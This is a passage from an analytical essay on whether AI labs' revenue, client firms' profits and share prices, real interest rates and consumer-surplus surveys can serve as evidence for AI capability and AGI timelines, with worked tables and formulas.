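The share s is mostly a guess. At the 2.2% that Nordhaus estimated for American innovators, the milestone would come at $440 billion of revenue. If a few dominant labs could collect half the value, revenue would have to reach $10 trillion. The table shows how many years revenue would take to reach the milestone, starting from $20 billion. The last row uses a slowdown that Erdil thought plausible for AI revenue, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

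| Growth of AI revenue | Companies collect 2.2% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Threefold a year | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 7.6 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| Threefold at first, then slowing | 5.9 | 14.5 | 34.6 |

The highest share is 23 times the lowest, but the two dates are less than three years apart if revenue triples each year. They are almost eight years apart if it grows 1.5-fold each year, and almost 29 if growth gradually slows. Uncertainty about who keeps the gains therefore has little effect on this forecast if growth stays fast, but a large effect if it slows. Greenblatt thought a slowdown was more likely than not, and gave around a 30% chance that revenue would keep growing at least as fast as its current rate until it reached $2 trillion.

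So far revenue has beaten the forecast. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $131 billion, compared with about $60 billion if revenue had tripled annually. Recalculating from $131 billion with the same 10% share puts the milestone in spring 2029 at threefold annual growth and in mid-2033 at 1.5-fold. A year of exceptional growth brought the date forward by only about half a year, while the choice between the two growth rates changes it by about four years.

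### A forecast from Anthropic's growth

In 2026 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, made a bolder argument from one company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, reaching roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025. Larsen expected the leading AI company to have annual revenue between $100 billion and $10 trillion when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. He defined AGI here as AI whose removal would slow AI research more than removing the human researchers would.

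Larsen chose the lower limit of $100 billion because AGI seemed unlikely within the year. He based the upper limit of $10 trillion on world output, roughly $100 trillion a year. If one company earned a tenth of that, the whole AI industry might earn half or more, which is hard to imagine without AGI. At tenfold annual growth, Anthropic would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI would arrive between those dates. He was more confident in the revenue range than in the growth rate.

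Anthropic is close to this schedule. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the run rate at nine times its level at the start of the year, and two more months like October would bring it to about $100 billion. But most of that growth came early in the year. From the end of July to the end of October, the run rate rose by 25%, or about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, Anthropic would reach $100 billion in early 2027, $1 trillion in autumn 2029 and $10 trillion in spring 2032, stretching Larsen's two-year window to more than five years. Three months is a short basis for a trend, though, and Anthropic's growth has slowed and recovered before.

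Limited computing capacity also makes tenfold annual revenue growth hard to sustain. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that the industry's capacity was growing about threefold a year. A lab whose capacity triples each year must earn 3.3 times as much per chip each year to grow revenue tenfold. It can move chips from research to serving customers, but only until the research chips run out. After that it has to charge more for the same computing, and competition may prevent that. Erdil found that revenue per chip stayed roughly constant from the release of ChatGPT to April 2025, so the industry's revenue growth in that period came from adding chips.

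### The case for using revenue

Developers can train a model to do well on a benchmark, but it is much harder to get thousands of firms to keep paying for a model that doesn't help them. Revenue is also distorted as a measure, and two ways of counting OpenAI's sales differed by 40%. But if revenue triples each year, an error of that size shifts a forecast by only about four months.

Unlike most benchmarks, revenue also has a natural ceiling, because AI companies can't collect more than the world produces. No one knows what benchmark score would mean that AI could do most jobs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye) points out that revenue growing threefold a year from $100 billion would match the world economy in about six years. The calculation is meant to show that within six years either the growth must slow or AI must have reshaped the economy, and is not offered as a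 reasonable forecast.

The revenue level at which to stop extrapolating is less clear. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting group's account of its own method, extends revenue of $20 billion at 4.1-fold annual growth until it reaches $100 trillion, around the end of 2031. That endpoint is 50 times Greenblatt's, but at that growth rate it takes less than three more years to reach.

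The persistence of AI companies' revenue growth is evidence that the technology is still improving quickly. You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely more than double it in a year. Software companies typically grow quickly for a year or two after they find a product that customers want, and then level off. Zoom and Moderna more than doubled their sales within a quarter during the COVID-19 pandemic, but their growth collapsed when the emergency driving demand passed. AI companies have kept growing without such an emergency, by releasing products that did more than the ones before.

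### Growth usually slows

When Anthropic applied to sell shares, it told investors that it expected its revenue growth to slow, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to be cautious in such documents, but the history of fast-growing industries supports the warning. Erdil gives the example of internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year on average from 1990 to 2000, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. The growth rate then fell by a factor of ten.

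Erdil used revenue to argue that full automation of remote work is probably decades away. He chose Nvidia's revenue because the company reports quarterly and sells to nearly every large developer and user of AI. He set the endpoint of his extrapolation by estimating total wages for remote work. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home earn 46% of wages, so US remote work earns $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the world total would be about $30 trillion if other countries were similar. Erdil lowered this estimate to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

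Extending Nvidia's growth rate put its annual revenue at $20 trillion seven to eight years after April 2025. Erdil didn't expect that rate to hold, because Nvidia had added a steady $20 billion of annualized revenue each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was already falling. If it kept adding revenue at that pace, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which he thought was far too pessimistic. His own median estimate for automation was 20 years, with about a 30% chance within ten.

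Erdil and Greenblatt disagree less about the trend than their dates suggest. Erdil required revenue of the entire $20 trillion, while Greenblatt required $2 trillion. Nvidia's revenue roughly doubles each year on Erdil's extended curve, so using Greenblatt's threshold would shorten Erdil's extrapolation by 3.3 years, to about four years, which matches Greenblatt's answer. Erdil's median is still 20 years, mostly because he expected growth to slow.

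The choice of company can also change the forecast. OpenAI roughly tripled its revenue in the year to August 2026. At that rate, its revenue would grow from $50 billion to $1 trillion by the summer of 2029, about a year and a half later than Anthropic's would at tenfold growth. At OpenAI's October and November pace, it would never reach $1 trillion. Extrapolating the labs' combined revenue avoids this problem, since some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking a larger rival.

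Larsen's revenue forecast also can't persuade anyone who doubts that AGI is near. Someone who thinks AGI is 20 years away will also think that Anthropic can't earn $10 trillion in 2028, because only AGI could earn so much so soon. Past revenue growth can persuade them if it was faster than they expected. High revenue alone wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived, either, because models only slightly better than today's might earn trillions after ten years of spreading through the economy. That explanation would be much less plausible if a company earned trillions by 2029, because other firms would have had little time to rebuild their work around AI.

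### If labs automate research first

Revenue would be a late warning if a lab automated its own research before it sold equally capable AI to others. The lab would earn no revenue from its models' internal work, and customers would need time to adopt the improved models after release.

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, includes revenue in a model that also allows for this kind of feedback. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, and finds that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. In symbols,

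R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀) / 15),

where E is the index score and the zeros mark today's values. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold revenue growth. If progress slowed to 7.5 points a year, revenue would grow 3.2-fold. The group then guesses how much the leading company will earn when the Automated Coder arrives and finds the score that goes with it.

The forecast ties revenue to capability and not directly to the date, so projected revenue grows faster when AI begins to accelerate research and more slowly when data centre growth slows. The formula omits other influences, such as profit margins and the share of a lab's computing that serves customers. The group tried to allow for these by assuming current growth of five- to sevenfold a year, well above Anthropic's pace since July.

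It gives more weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, put current uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and expected the Automated Coder at an uplift of about 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If uplift today were only 1.1, it would take 38 months. Estimates of current uplift vary widely. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measured 1.04 to 1.2, but thinks this is too low because people who relied on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated 4 in an April 2026 survey.

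Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and the length of coding tasks that AI can finish all gave similar dates. This agreement is limited evidence for those dates, because the forecasting group chose many of the parameters by judgement and says it may have unintentionally favoured its existing views.

Erdil doubts that automated research could get far ahead of the economy. A researcher's job includes much more than writing code, and progress also needs computing power for experiments and data from real use. In 2025 he estimated about a 10% chance that, within the following decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for several months without computing capacity doubling. If he is right, AI will have to spread widely before progress accelerates, so revenue will rise first. If research can instead speed up inside a single lab, the most important change might not affect sales until it was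 well under way.

### Progress or diffusion

Revenue can grow because AI improves or because more people use it, and even a perfect record of revenue doesn't separate the two. Adoption of a single product usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as the market fills. A coding tool that has reached a tenth of its possible customers can increase its sales tenfold without improving, if all customers use it equally, but to grow further it would have to do something new.

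You and Bye suggest that AI revenue may be a stack of S-curves, with ChatGPT and coding agents each starting one. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. It rose only about 25% between August and the end of October. Growth from a wave of adoption would slow in this way.

Companies kept releasing new models in those months, including GPT-6 Astra, so better models don't always bring a new surge in revenue. You and Bye say the next surge could come from agents that handle large projects or from the automation of office work beyond coding. If neither were achievable, a forecaster who extrapolated revenue during the current surge would predict capabilities that never came.

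The distinction matters less for forecasts of AI's economic size. You and Bye argue that if the two labs' revenue exceeds $300 billion by August 2027 and benchmark scores keep rising until then, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress then stops.

### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

Some AI developers believe today's models can already do a large share of office work, but if so, it is odd that firms pay so little for them. People usually explain this by saying that businesses are slow to adopt new technology. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls that explanation "cope", meaning a way to avoid an unwelcome fact. He thinks the models can't do most of the work.

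Patel compares AI with a new employee. Firms hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow, applicants are hard to judge, and a bad choice is expensive. An AI with human abilities would be far easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and once one copy had proved itself, the company could add as many more as it liked. Patel cites the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants find a place in a new economy straight away. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would spend trillions on AI that could replace them.

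Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this from examples. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a separate training programme for every small task in every workplace. Human workers learn such tasks from a few corrections. He sees AI labs' spending on exercises that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet as indirect evidence for his view, since a model that could learn as people do wouldn't need them.

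Patel uses revenue to decide what counts as AGI, which he defines as AI that could automate 95% of knowledge work. In 2020 he would have expected a model as good as Google's Gemini 3 to automate half of that work. When Gemini 3 did not, he concluded that knowledge work required more than he had realised.

He also wrote that the labs' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", which doesn't fit his own figures. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $30 billion at the end of 2025. Four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, would put the target at $300 trillion, about three times the world's annual output. In a later interview he put all human wages at upwards of $50 trillion, which is about three orders of magnitude above $30 billion. The "trillions" he expected firms to spend are about two orders above it. If revenue triples every year, each order of magnitude takes 2.1 years,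 so the mistake adds two to four years to any forecast based on it.

### Amodei's reply

Patel put his argument to Amodei in the 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that model capabilities are growing exponentially and fast, and that their spread through the economy is too, but with a lag. He gave the example of Claude Code, which is easy to set up but which large companies adopt many months after individual developers and start-ups do. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, leaders have to justify the expense, and managers have to plan the introduction for perhaps 3,000 developers.

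Large companies' slower adoption is good evidence that diffusion takes time, because they can buy the same product as the faster adopters. Missing abilities explain the delay only if large companies need more from the tool. Some do, because their code is older and their rules are stricter. Amodei also sells the product, so he has a reason to blame slow sales on the buyers.

Amodei agreed with Patel that if AGI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", existed, everyone in the room would know. He expected it within one to three years, and trillions of dollars in revenue one or two years after that. He thought a delay of up to five years was possible but unlikely. He therefore expected trillions in revenue before 2030.

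Anthropic's spending is consistent with this uncertainty. It has to reserve computing capacity a year or two ahead. Amodei explained that if it bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. It therefore buys less than tenfold growth would require. Patel found this hard to reconcile with Amodei's short timelines. He said he would buy $5 trillion worth of computing to run AIs that were real geniuses, since they could start their own companies if existing ones were slow to hire them. Amodei answered that even geniuses would have to wait for clinical trials, factories and regulators.

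Patel also pressed Amodei on learning. Amodei said that users of coding agents rarely complained that the agents didn't know their company, because a model can read all of the code at once. Patel replied that programming is unusual, since few other jobs keep what a worker needs to know in written form. If Patel is right, revenue should come mainly from jobs that do, and the importance of coding agents to revenue growth in 2026 supports this.

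The size of that growth is harder for Patel to explain. In December 2025 he expected AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue had reached $131 billion by October 2026, and You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion that August. If revenue shows what models can do, as Patel argued, they became useful much faster than he expected.

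### How far low revenue implies low capability

Pass-through could also keep revenue low while models do valuable work. To see how much it could explain, we can write revenue as a product:

R = V × c × d × s.

V is the $20 trillion value of remote work, c is the share of it that AI can do, d is the share of that work that people give to AI, and s is the share of the resulting value that AI companies collect. The table shows the capability c that would produce the observed revenue if d were 10%.

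| Share of value that AI companies collect | c at the end of 2025 ($30 billion) | c at the end of October 2026 ($131 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 13% |
| 10% | 15% | 66% |
| 2.2% | 68% | over 100% (impossible) |

A forecaster who knew only the revenue at the end of 2025 and guessed the rate of use correctly still couldn't have told whether AI could do 3% or 68% of remote work. The range is wider if d is also unknown. Low revenue is therefore poor evidence of how far models fall short of human workers.

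Revenue is better evidence that models do fall short of doing all remote work. If models at the end of 2025 could have done all of it, and firms had adopted them at once, as Patel thinks they would, AI companies must have been collecting only 0.15% of its value. Competition couldn't have pushed their share so low, because prices also have to cover the cost of computing. Erdil expects that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces, and he estimates that one brain roughly equals one Nvidia H100 chip. In 2025 AI companies earned about $10,000 a year per chip. If that revenue roughly covered the cost of computing, an AI replacing a worker paid $50,000 would bring in at least 20% of the wage. Even if the AI needed only a tenth of the computing power, the share would be 2%, about 13 times 0.15%.

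A value of 2.2% is probably too low for s, because Nordhaus measured innovators' profits, while revenue also pays for chips and electricity. The table's impossible entry also suggests that s is higher. At a share of 2.2%, revenue of $131 billion would mean that AI was already doing work worth $6 trillion a year, or 30% of all remote work, which is hard to reconcile with the small effect that Carollo and colleagues found on national productivity. Some of the revenue comes from people's private use, so the true figure would be lower, but probably not by enough to fit their finding. If revenue passes $440 billion while people still do most remote work, a 2.2% share will be impossible at any rate of adoption, unless much of the revenue comes from other uses.

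## Profits and share prices of firms that use AI

AI companies' revenue is a cost to the firms that buy AI. If AI earns or saves those firms more than it costs, and competition doesn't force them to pass on the gain, their profits should rise. Evidence on whether this has happened comes from executives and published accounts.

### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). 69% of their firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The researchers estimated an average productivity gain of 0.29% by counting any gain below 5% as 2.5% and any larger gain as 7.5%, and treating losses the same way.

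Pass-through to customers can't easily explain such a low figure, because the survey defined productivity as sales volume per employee, which doesn't fall when a firm cuts its prices. Some executives may have thought of revenue instead, since their accounts record revenue. Taken at face value, though, the answers suggest that the typical firm had gained little by the end of 2025.

The executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7% on average, although 60% still expected no effect on productivity. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.3%, and German and Australian executives expected 0.9%. The American and British panels have a good record of predicting their own firms' sales and staff numbers a year ahead, but the effect of a new technology over three years is harder to foresee. American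 employees who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 American finance executives how much AI had changed their firm's revenue, employment and output per worker. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives a rise in revenue per worker of 0.6% in 2025 and an expected 1.8% in 2026. The executives directly reported consistently larger gains in output per worker.

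The researchers attribute the gap mainly to delay, because the benefits of experiments and training come late. Pass-through to lower prices would produce the same gap, because a price cut lowers revenue per worker but not output per worker. The direct reports for 2025 closely match the revenue-based figures for 2026 in all four sectors of the survey, which is consistent with delay. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives, so the match shows only that their answers are consistent with each other.

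*The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey report (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that 37% of respondents in May and June 2026 credited AI with some part of their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Meanwhile, the share of AI-using organisations that were extending it across the business rose from 38% to 44%. About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant, and that share was also flat. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

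The 37% is a share of organisations, not a dollar amount, so profits from AI could have grown within that group. Some of the benefits would also never raise total profits. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because coding agents let it build its own, which saves the buyer money but loses the software company a sale. Respondents also reported more satisfied customers, who may be getting a better product at the old price.

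When public companies' executives discuss AI's benefits, they talk almost entirely about the future. *AI and Productivity* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, used a language model to analyse nearly 490,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. According to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*, AI's share of all sentences about productivity rose from 1.5% at the end of 2022 to 15.6% at the end of 2025. About 95% of the AI sentences were about the future, compared with 74% of other sentences about productivity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, adds that the 95% has held steady since 2023. If the gains predicted in 2023 were arriving, executives should have been reporting more of them as results by 2025.

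Executives have reason to sound hopeful to investors, so the economist Aakash Kalyani prefers to watch what firms do. Firms that speak optimistically about AI have also invested more. However, Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, found that the largest of these firms accounted for all the growth in public companies' capital and research spending in 2025. Lichtenberg describes the increase as concentrated among technology companies building AI infrastructure, so it reflects the sales that AI suppliers expect more than any profit their customers have made.

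### Profit margins since ChatGPT

Job, Choudary and colleagues, working with the Boston Consulting Group's research arm, the BCG Henderson Institute, scored the jobs at 800 US public firms by how much of the work generative AI could automate or assist. They found no correlation between a sector's score and the change in its profit margins since ChatGPT's launch. Finance, technology and media scored highest, and their margins stagnated or fell. Differences in AI adoption between sectors didn't explain the result. The researchers concluded that firms' productivity gains appear to be "competed away" to customers or suppliers.

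Margins would look the same if firms had made no gains to compete away. The survey figures also suggest that any gains were too small to detect in margins. *Firm Data on AI* found that British executives in information and communications reported the largest gain of any sector, 0.8%. If staff costs are 30% of revenue, that gain saves 0.24% of revenue. A firm that kept all of it would raise its margin from, say, 12% to 12.24%, and margins move by more than that for many other reasons, such as changes in interest rates in finance or advertising budgets in media. To show that firms had made gains and passed them on, the consultants would need evidence of lower prices or better products in the sectors most exposed to AI. They advise firms to look for new markets instead of using AI only to speed up existing work, and strategy firms sell that kind of advice.

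*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate 510 large American companies' use of AI in each year from 2016 to 2025, based on passages about AI in their annual reports. Ratings ran from 1 (none) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). The study compared each company's net profit margin with its own margin in other years and with those of companies in the same sector and year. Margins did not differ significantly between levels 1 and 4. At level 5, they were higher by 2.6 percentage points in technology companies and by 15 points elsewhere.

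The 15-point difference is too large to be a plausible effect of AI alone, since the average margin in the whole sample was 12%. It also rests on only 19 cases outside technology. Revenue per employee was no higher at level 5, though it would be expected to rise if AI had made staff so much more productive. Yu and colleagues warn that their results are correlations, and that successful companies can better afford to adopt AI.

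The lack of a difference at lower levels is weak evidence too. At level 3, where companies use AI in particular products or processes, the standard error was 1.4 percentage points, almost six times the 0.24-point gain in the example. Hitt and Brynjolfsson had the same trouble detecting the effect of computers on firms' profits. Adoption may also lower profits at first. When Yu and colleagues did not control for trends within each sector, companies outside technology had margins 2.7 points lower at level 3 than at level 1. This fits the J-curve of early costs and later gains. An investor who saw falling margins at such a company might conclude that AI didn't work when the company was still learning to use it.

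### A gain that rivals can copy

Randomized experiments can detect gains that are too small to find in company accounts. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers seven experiments run between September 2023 and June 2024 at one of the world's largest cross-border online retailers. In most of them, the company added AI to the service for a random group of shoppers and gave the others the usual version at the same prices. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. AI-written product descriptions and AI that interpreted search queries each raised sales by about 2–3%. AI-written titles for Google advertisements had no detectable effect.

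The four applications with positive effects added about $5 in sales per shopper a year. Shoppers were more likely to buy, but they didn't spend more per purchase or return more goods. If the retailer kept 5 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it would earn 25 cents a year per shopper, minus the cost of running the AI. The size of each effect depended on what the AI replaced. Shoppers without the chatbot received an automatic message that no help was available, so the 16.3% effect compares an AI answer with no answer.

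Some of the extra purchases may have come from competitors. Suppose two shops share 10,000 shoppers who each buy one item. Each shop earns $2 per order, and a chatbot costs $500.

| | Neither has a chatbot | Only shop A has one | Both have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A's orders | 5,000 | 5,800 | 5,000 |
| Shop B's orders | 5,000 | 4,200 | 5,000 |
| Shop A's profit | $10,000 | $11,100 | $9,500 |
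| Shop B's profit | $10,000 | $8,400 | $9,500 |

Shop A gains 16% more orders as long as shop B has no chatbot. Once both have one, each is back to 5,000 orders and earns $500 less than at the start, while shoppers get better service at the same prices. Shop A can't give up its chatbot while shop B keeps one, because its orders would fall to 4,200. If shop A withheld the chatbot from a random half of shoppers, those who had it would still order about 19% more than those who didn't. An experiment would therefore still show that the chatbot increased orders, even though both shops' profits had fallen.

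The gain would last if the chatbot led people to buy things they wouldn't otherwise have bought from any retailer. Fang and colleagues observed only one retailer, so they can't tell how many of the extra purchases were of this kind. They accept that competition might offset the gains once the whole industry adopts such tools. The survey of finance executives has the same problem. Baslandze and colleagues found the largest productivity gains at firms that invested in AI to improve their products or to reach and serve customers better. Winning customers from a rival raises a firm's revenue per worker but may not raise the industry's.

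The experiments still come closer to measuring AI capability than the firms' accounts do. If a retailer repeated the same experiment each year, comparing the newest model with the same old version of its service, it could track how much more useful the models had become. Companies rarely publish such a series, and they may be more willing to publish successes than failures.

### What share prices reveal

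A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect, discounted for time and risk, so it can respond to a new AI model within days. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study by Eisfeldt and others, which found that companies whose employees did work highly exposed to AI gained 5% in value relative to others in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Investors evidently expected these companies to keep some of the benefit from AI.

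The 5% doesn't show how capable investors thought AI would become. A company's shares would rise by 5% if investors expected savings worth 10% of its value and thought it would keep half, or if they expected savings worth 50% and thought it would keep a tenth. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast, lists further complications. A company's products may complement AI or compete with it, AI may help rivals overtake it, and governments may take any windfall.

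Investors can also be wrong, but this is hard to prove. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* calls this a joint-test problem. To call a share overpriced, an analyst needs a model of what it should be worth, and when the price and the model disagree, either could be wrong. Some cases are clearer. Yu and colleagues mention the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose by over 600% after it announced that it would rebrand as NewBird AI.

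Yu and colleagues compared companies' market value with the book value of their assets. The ratio was 13–15% higher for technology companies that used AI than for those that used it little or not at all. The difference mostly disappeared when the researchers compared companies within the same sector and year. Investors seem to have valued the whole technology sector more highly, whether or not a particular company used AI well.

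### Real interest rates

Share prices also may not rise when AI speeds up growth. In the formula D / (r − g), a share's value doesn't change if AI raises the required return r and the expected growth rate g by the same amount. The required return depends partly on the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation), which can itself be a signal of fast growth.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made the case for it in 2023. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates rise. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In a simple form of the standard model, the real interest rate is

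r = ρ + γg + m,

where ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth of their spending, γ is how quickly extra spending loses value to them as they get richer, and m is the yearly chance that they won't live to use their savings. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no such danger, r is 3%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), which models how people save when they expect such a change, gives a rate of about 35% once growth reaches 30%.

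Long-term real interest rates are useful as a signal because it doesn't matter which firm makes the profit. If AI saves a translation bureau $350,000, the gain may go to the bureau, its customers or the software supplier, but in each case someone can spend more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries over time and found that these rates were higher when people expected faster growth.

Real interest rates were low when the debate began. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* gives a one-year rate of 1.2% in May 2023, and calls it "utterly at odds" with AGI arriving within 20 years. The one-year rate is a poor test, because it depends mostly on the year ahead. The 30-year rate, then 1.6%, is a better one. Suppose growth might jump from 2% to 30% in 20 years' time and stay there for the last ten years of a 30-year bond. The formula gives these yields:

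| Chance that investors give to the jump | Yield on the 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

The yield rises slowly at first because money from a bond is worth little to people who have become rich, so the bond's price depends mostly on the case where growth stays normal. A yield of 1.6% would be hard to explain if most investors had given the jump a 50% chance, but it fits a 10% chance almost as well as no chance. It was also 1.4 points below the 3% that the formula gives for ordinary growth. Either the assumed values of ρ and γ are wrong or other forces, such as central banks and the demand for safe assets, were holding rates down. Errors of that size would hide a 10% chance of explosive growth.

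Interest rates also reflect what investors believe, and investors may be slow to notice progress in AI. Someone better informed can't easily correct their mistake, because that person would have to borrow for decades at today's low rate and wait. If they were right about a catastrophe, they would never collect the profit.

How the gains are divided may also affect interest rates. If a few owners of AI companies collected most of the gains and everyone else feared for their wages, most people might save more, which would lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* describes a related effect. In its model, households expect their share of AI's labour to depend on their wealth when AI arrives, so they compete to build up wealth beforehand. Interest rates then reflect that competition as well as expected growth.

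A 2025 study by Andrews and Farboodi, cited in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that US bond yields fell around the releases of AI models, most of them proprietary. If a better model makes investors expect faster growth, yields should rise. But yields respond to surprises, so a release that disappoints investors can lower them even if the model is the best so far.

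Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that long-term yields moved in the opposite direction around their releases, so the overall effect of AI releases on yields may be smaller than the earlier study suggested. The pattern was similar for ordinary government bonds, corporate bonds and inflation-protected bonds, so changes in expected inflation probably don't explain it. Björkegren thinks investors may expect open and closed models to have different economic effects. They may expect open models to spread the gains widely and closed ones to concentrate them, in which case interest rates would depend on who keeps the gains after all.

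## What users say AI is worth to them

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing for them, so much of the benefit they get never appears in firms' accounts or share prices. Economists can estimate this consumer surplus by asking users how much money they would want to go without AI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues did this in July 2025 and again in March 2026 for *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026).

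### One offer per person

The researchers recruited American AI users through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and matched the sample to the adult population by age, gender and ethnicity. They offered each person one randomly chosen payment of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500 to go without every AI tool, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for a month starting the next morning.

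A single answer shows only whether a person's price is above or below the offer. Together the answers trace a demand curve, which the researchers smoothed with a standard statistical formula. The share of users who keep AI when someone offers them p dollars is

1 / (1 + (p / m)^β),

where m is the median valuation, the offer that half of users would accept, and β sets how quickly people give in as the offer rises. The mean valuation is the area under this curve. If 30% of users would refuse both $100 and $101, for example, the step between those two offers adds 30 cents to the mean. The researchers stopped adding at $500, their highest offer.

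| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean valuation per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total for March 2026 is $124.50 a month × 115.3 million users × 12 months, or $172 billion. The user count comes from a separate survey of AI adoption and covers only adults under 65, so the total leaves out older users. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher valuations and $19 billion from new users. The rest came from applying the higher valuations to the new users.

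The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the estimate on a web page by Nguyen, *What is generative AI worth?* The total reached $183 billion in July 2026, up 58% from a year earlier but only 6% from March. Individual valuations fell slightly after March, so all of the growth since then came from new users.

HSBC's *The billions of AI consumer surplus*, a research note from the same month, starts from the March total and projects that it will reach $250 billion in 2027. If the total kept growing at its March-to-July pace, it would not reach that level until spring 2028.

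### A few people account for most of the total

The mean is about 11 times the median. Using the median in the calculation would give $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion.

The mean is still the right basis for a total. If three friends value AI at $1, $11 and $363 a month, its total value to them is $375, which is three times the mean of $125. Three times the median is $33, less than a tenth of the $363 that AI is worth to the third friend. The median describes what a typical user would accept to give up AI for a month, which is $11 in this example.

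The mean depends on a small number of people whose valuations the survey measures worst. In March 2026, 12% of respondents refused $500. Counted at exactly $500 each, they contribute $60 to the mean, nearly half of it. Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* reports the same pattern in a survey from the end of 2024, in which 44% of users would have given up AI for $1 and 12% would have refused $400. About half of that survey's $98 mean comes from the part of the curve between $150 and $400.

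The mean also depends on where the researchers cap the curve. A median of $11.48 and a mean of $124.50 imply that β is about 0.41. When β is below 1, the area under the curve grows without limit as the cap rises. The table shows results for the same curve with three different caps.

| Highest valuation counted | Mean per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
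| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

The $172 billion estimate depends partly on the $500 cap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose. They call the cap conservative, since some people would hold out for more. But a curve with an infinite mean can't be right for very high offers, because nobody can value a chatbot at more than everything they own. The curve also fits poorly at $500, where it implies that about 17% of users would refuse, but only 12% did.

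### Answers without money at stake

The survey didn't require anyone to give up AI, and nobody received the payment. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias. *Do people always pay less than they say?* (Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual pattern as people overstating their preferences when the money isn't real.

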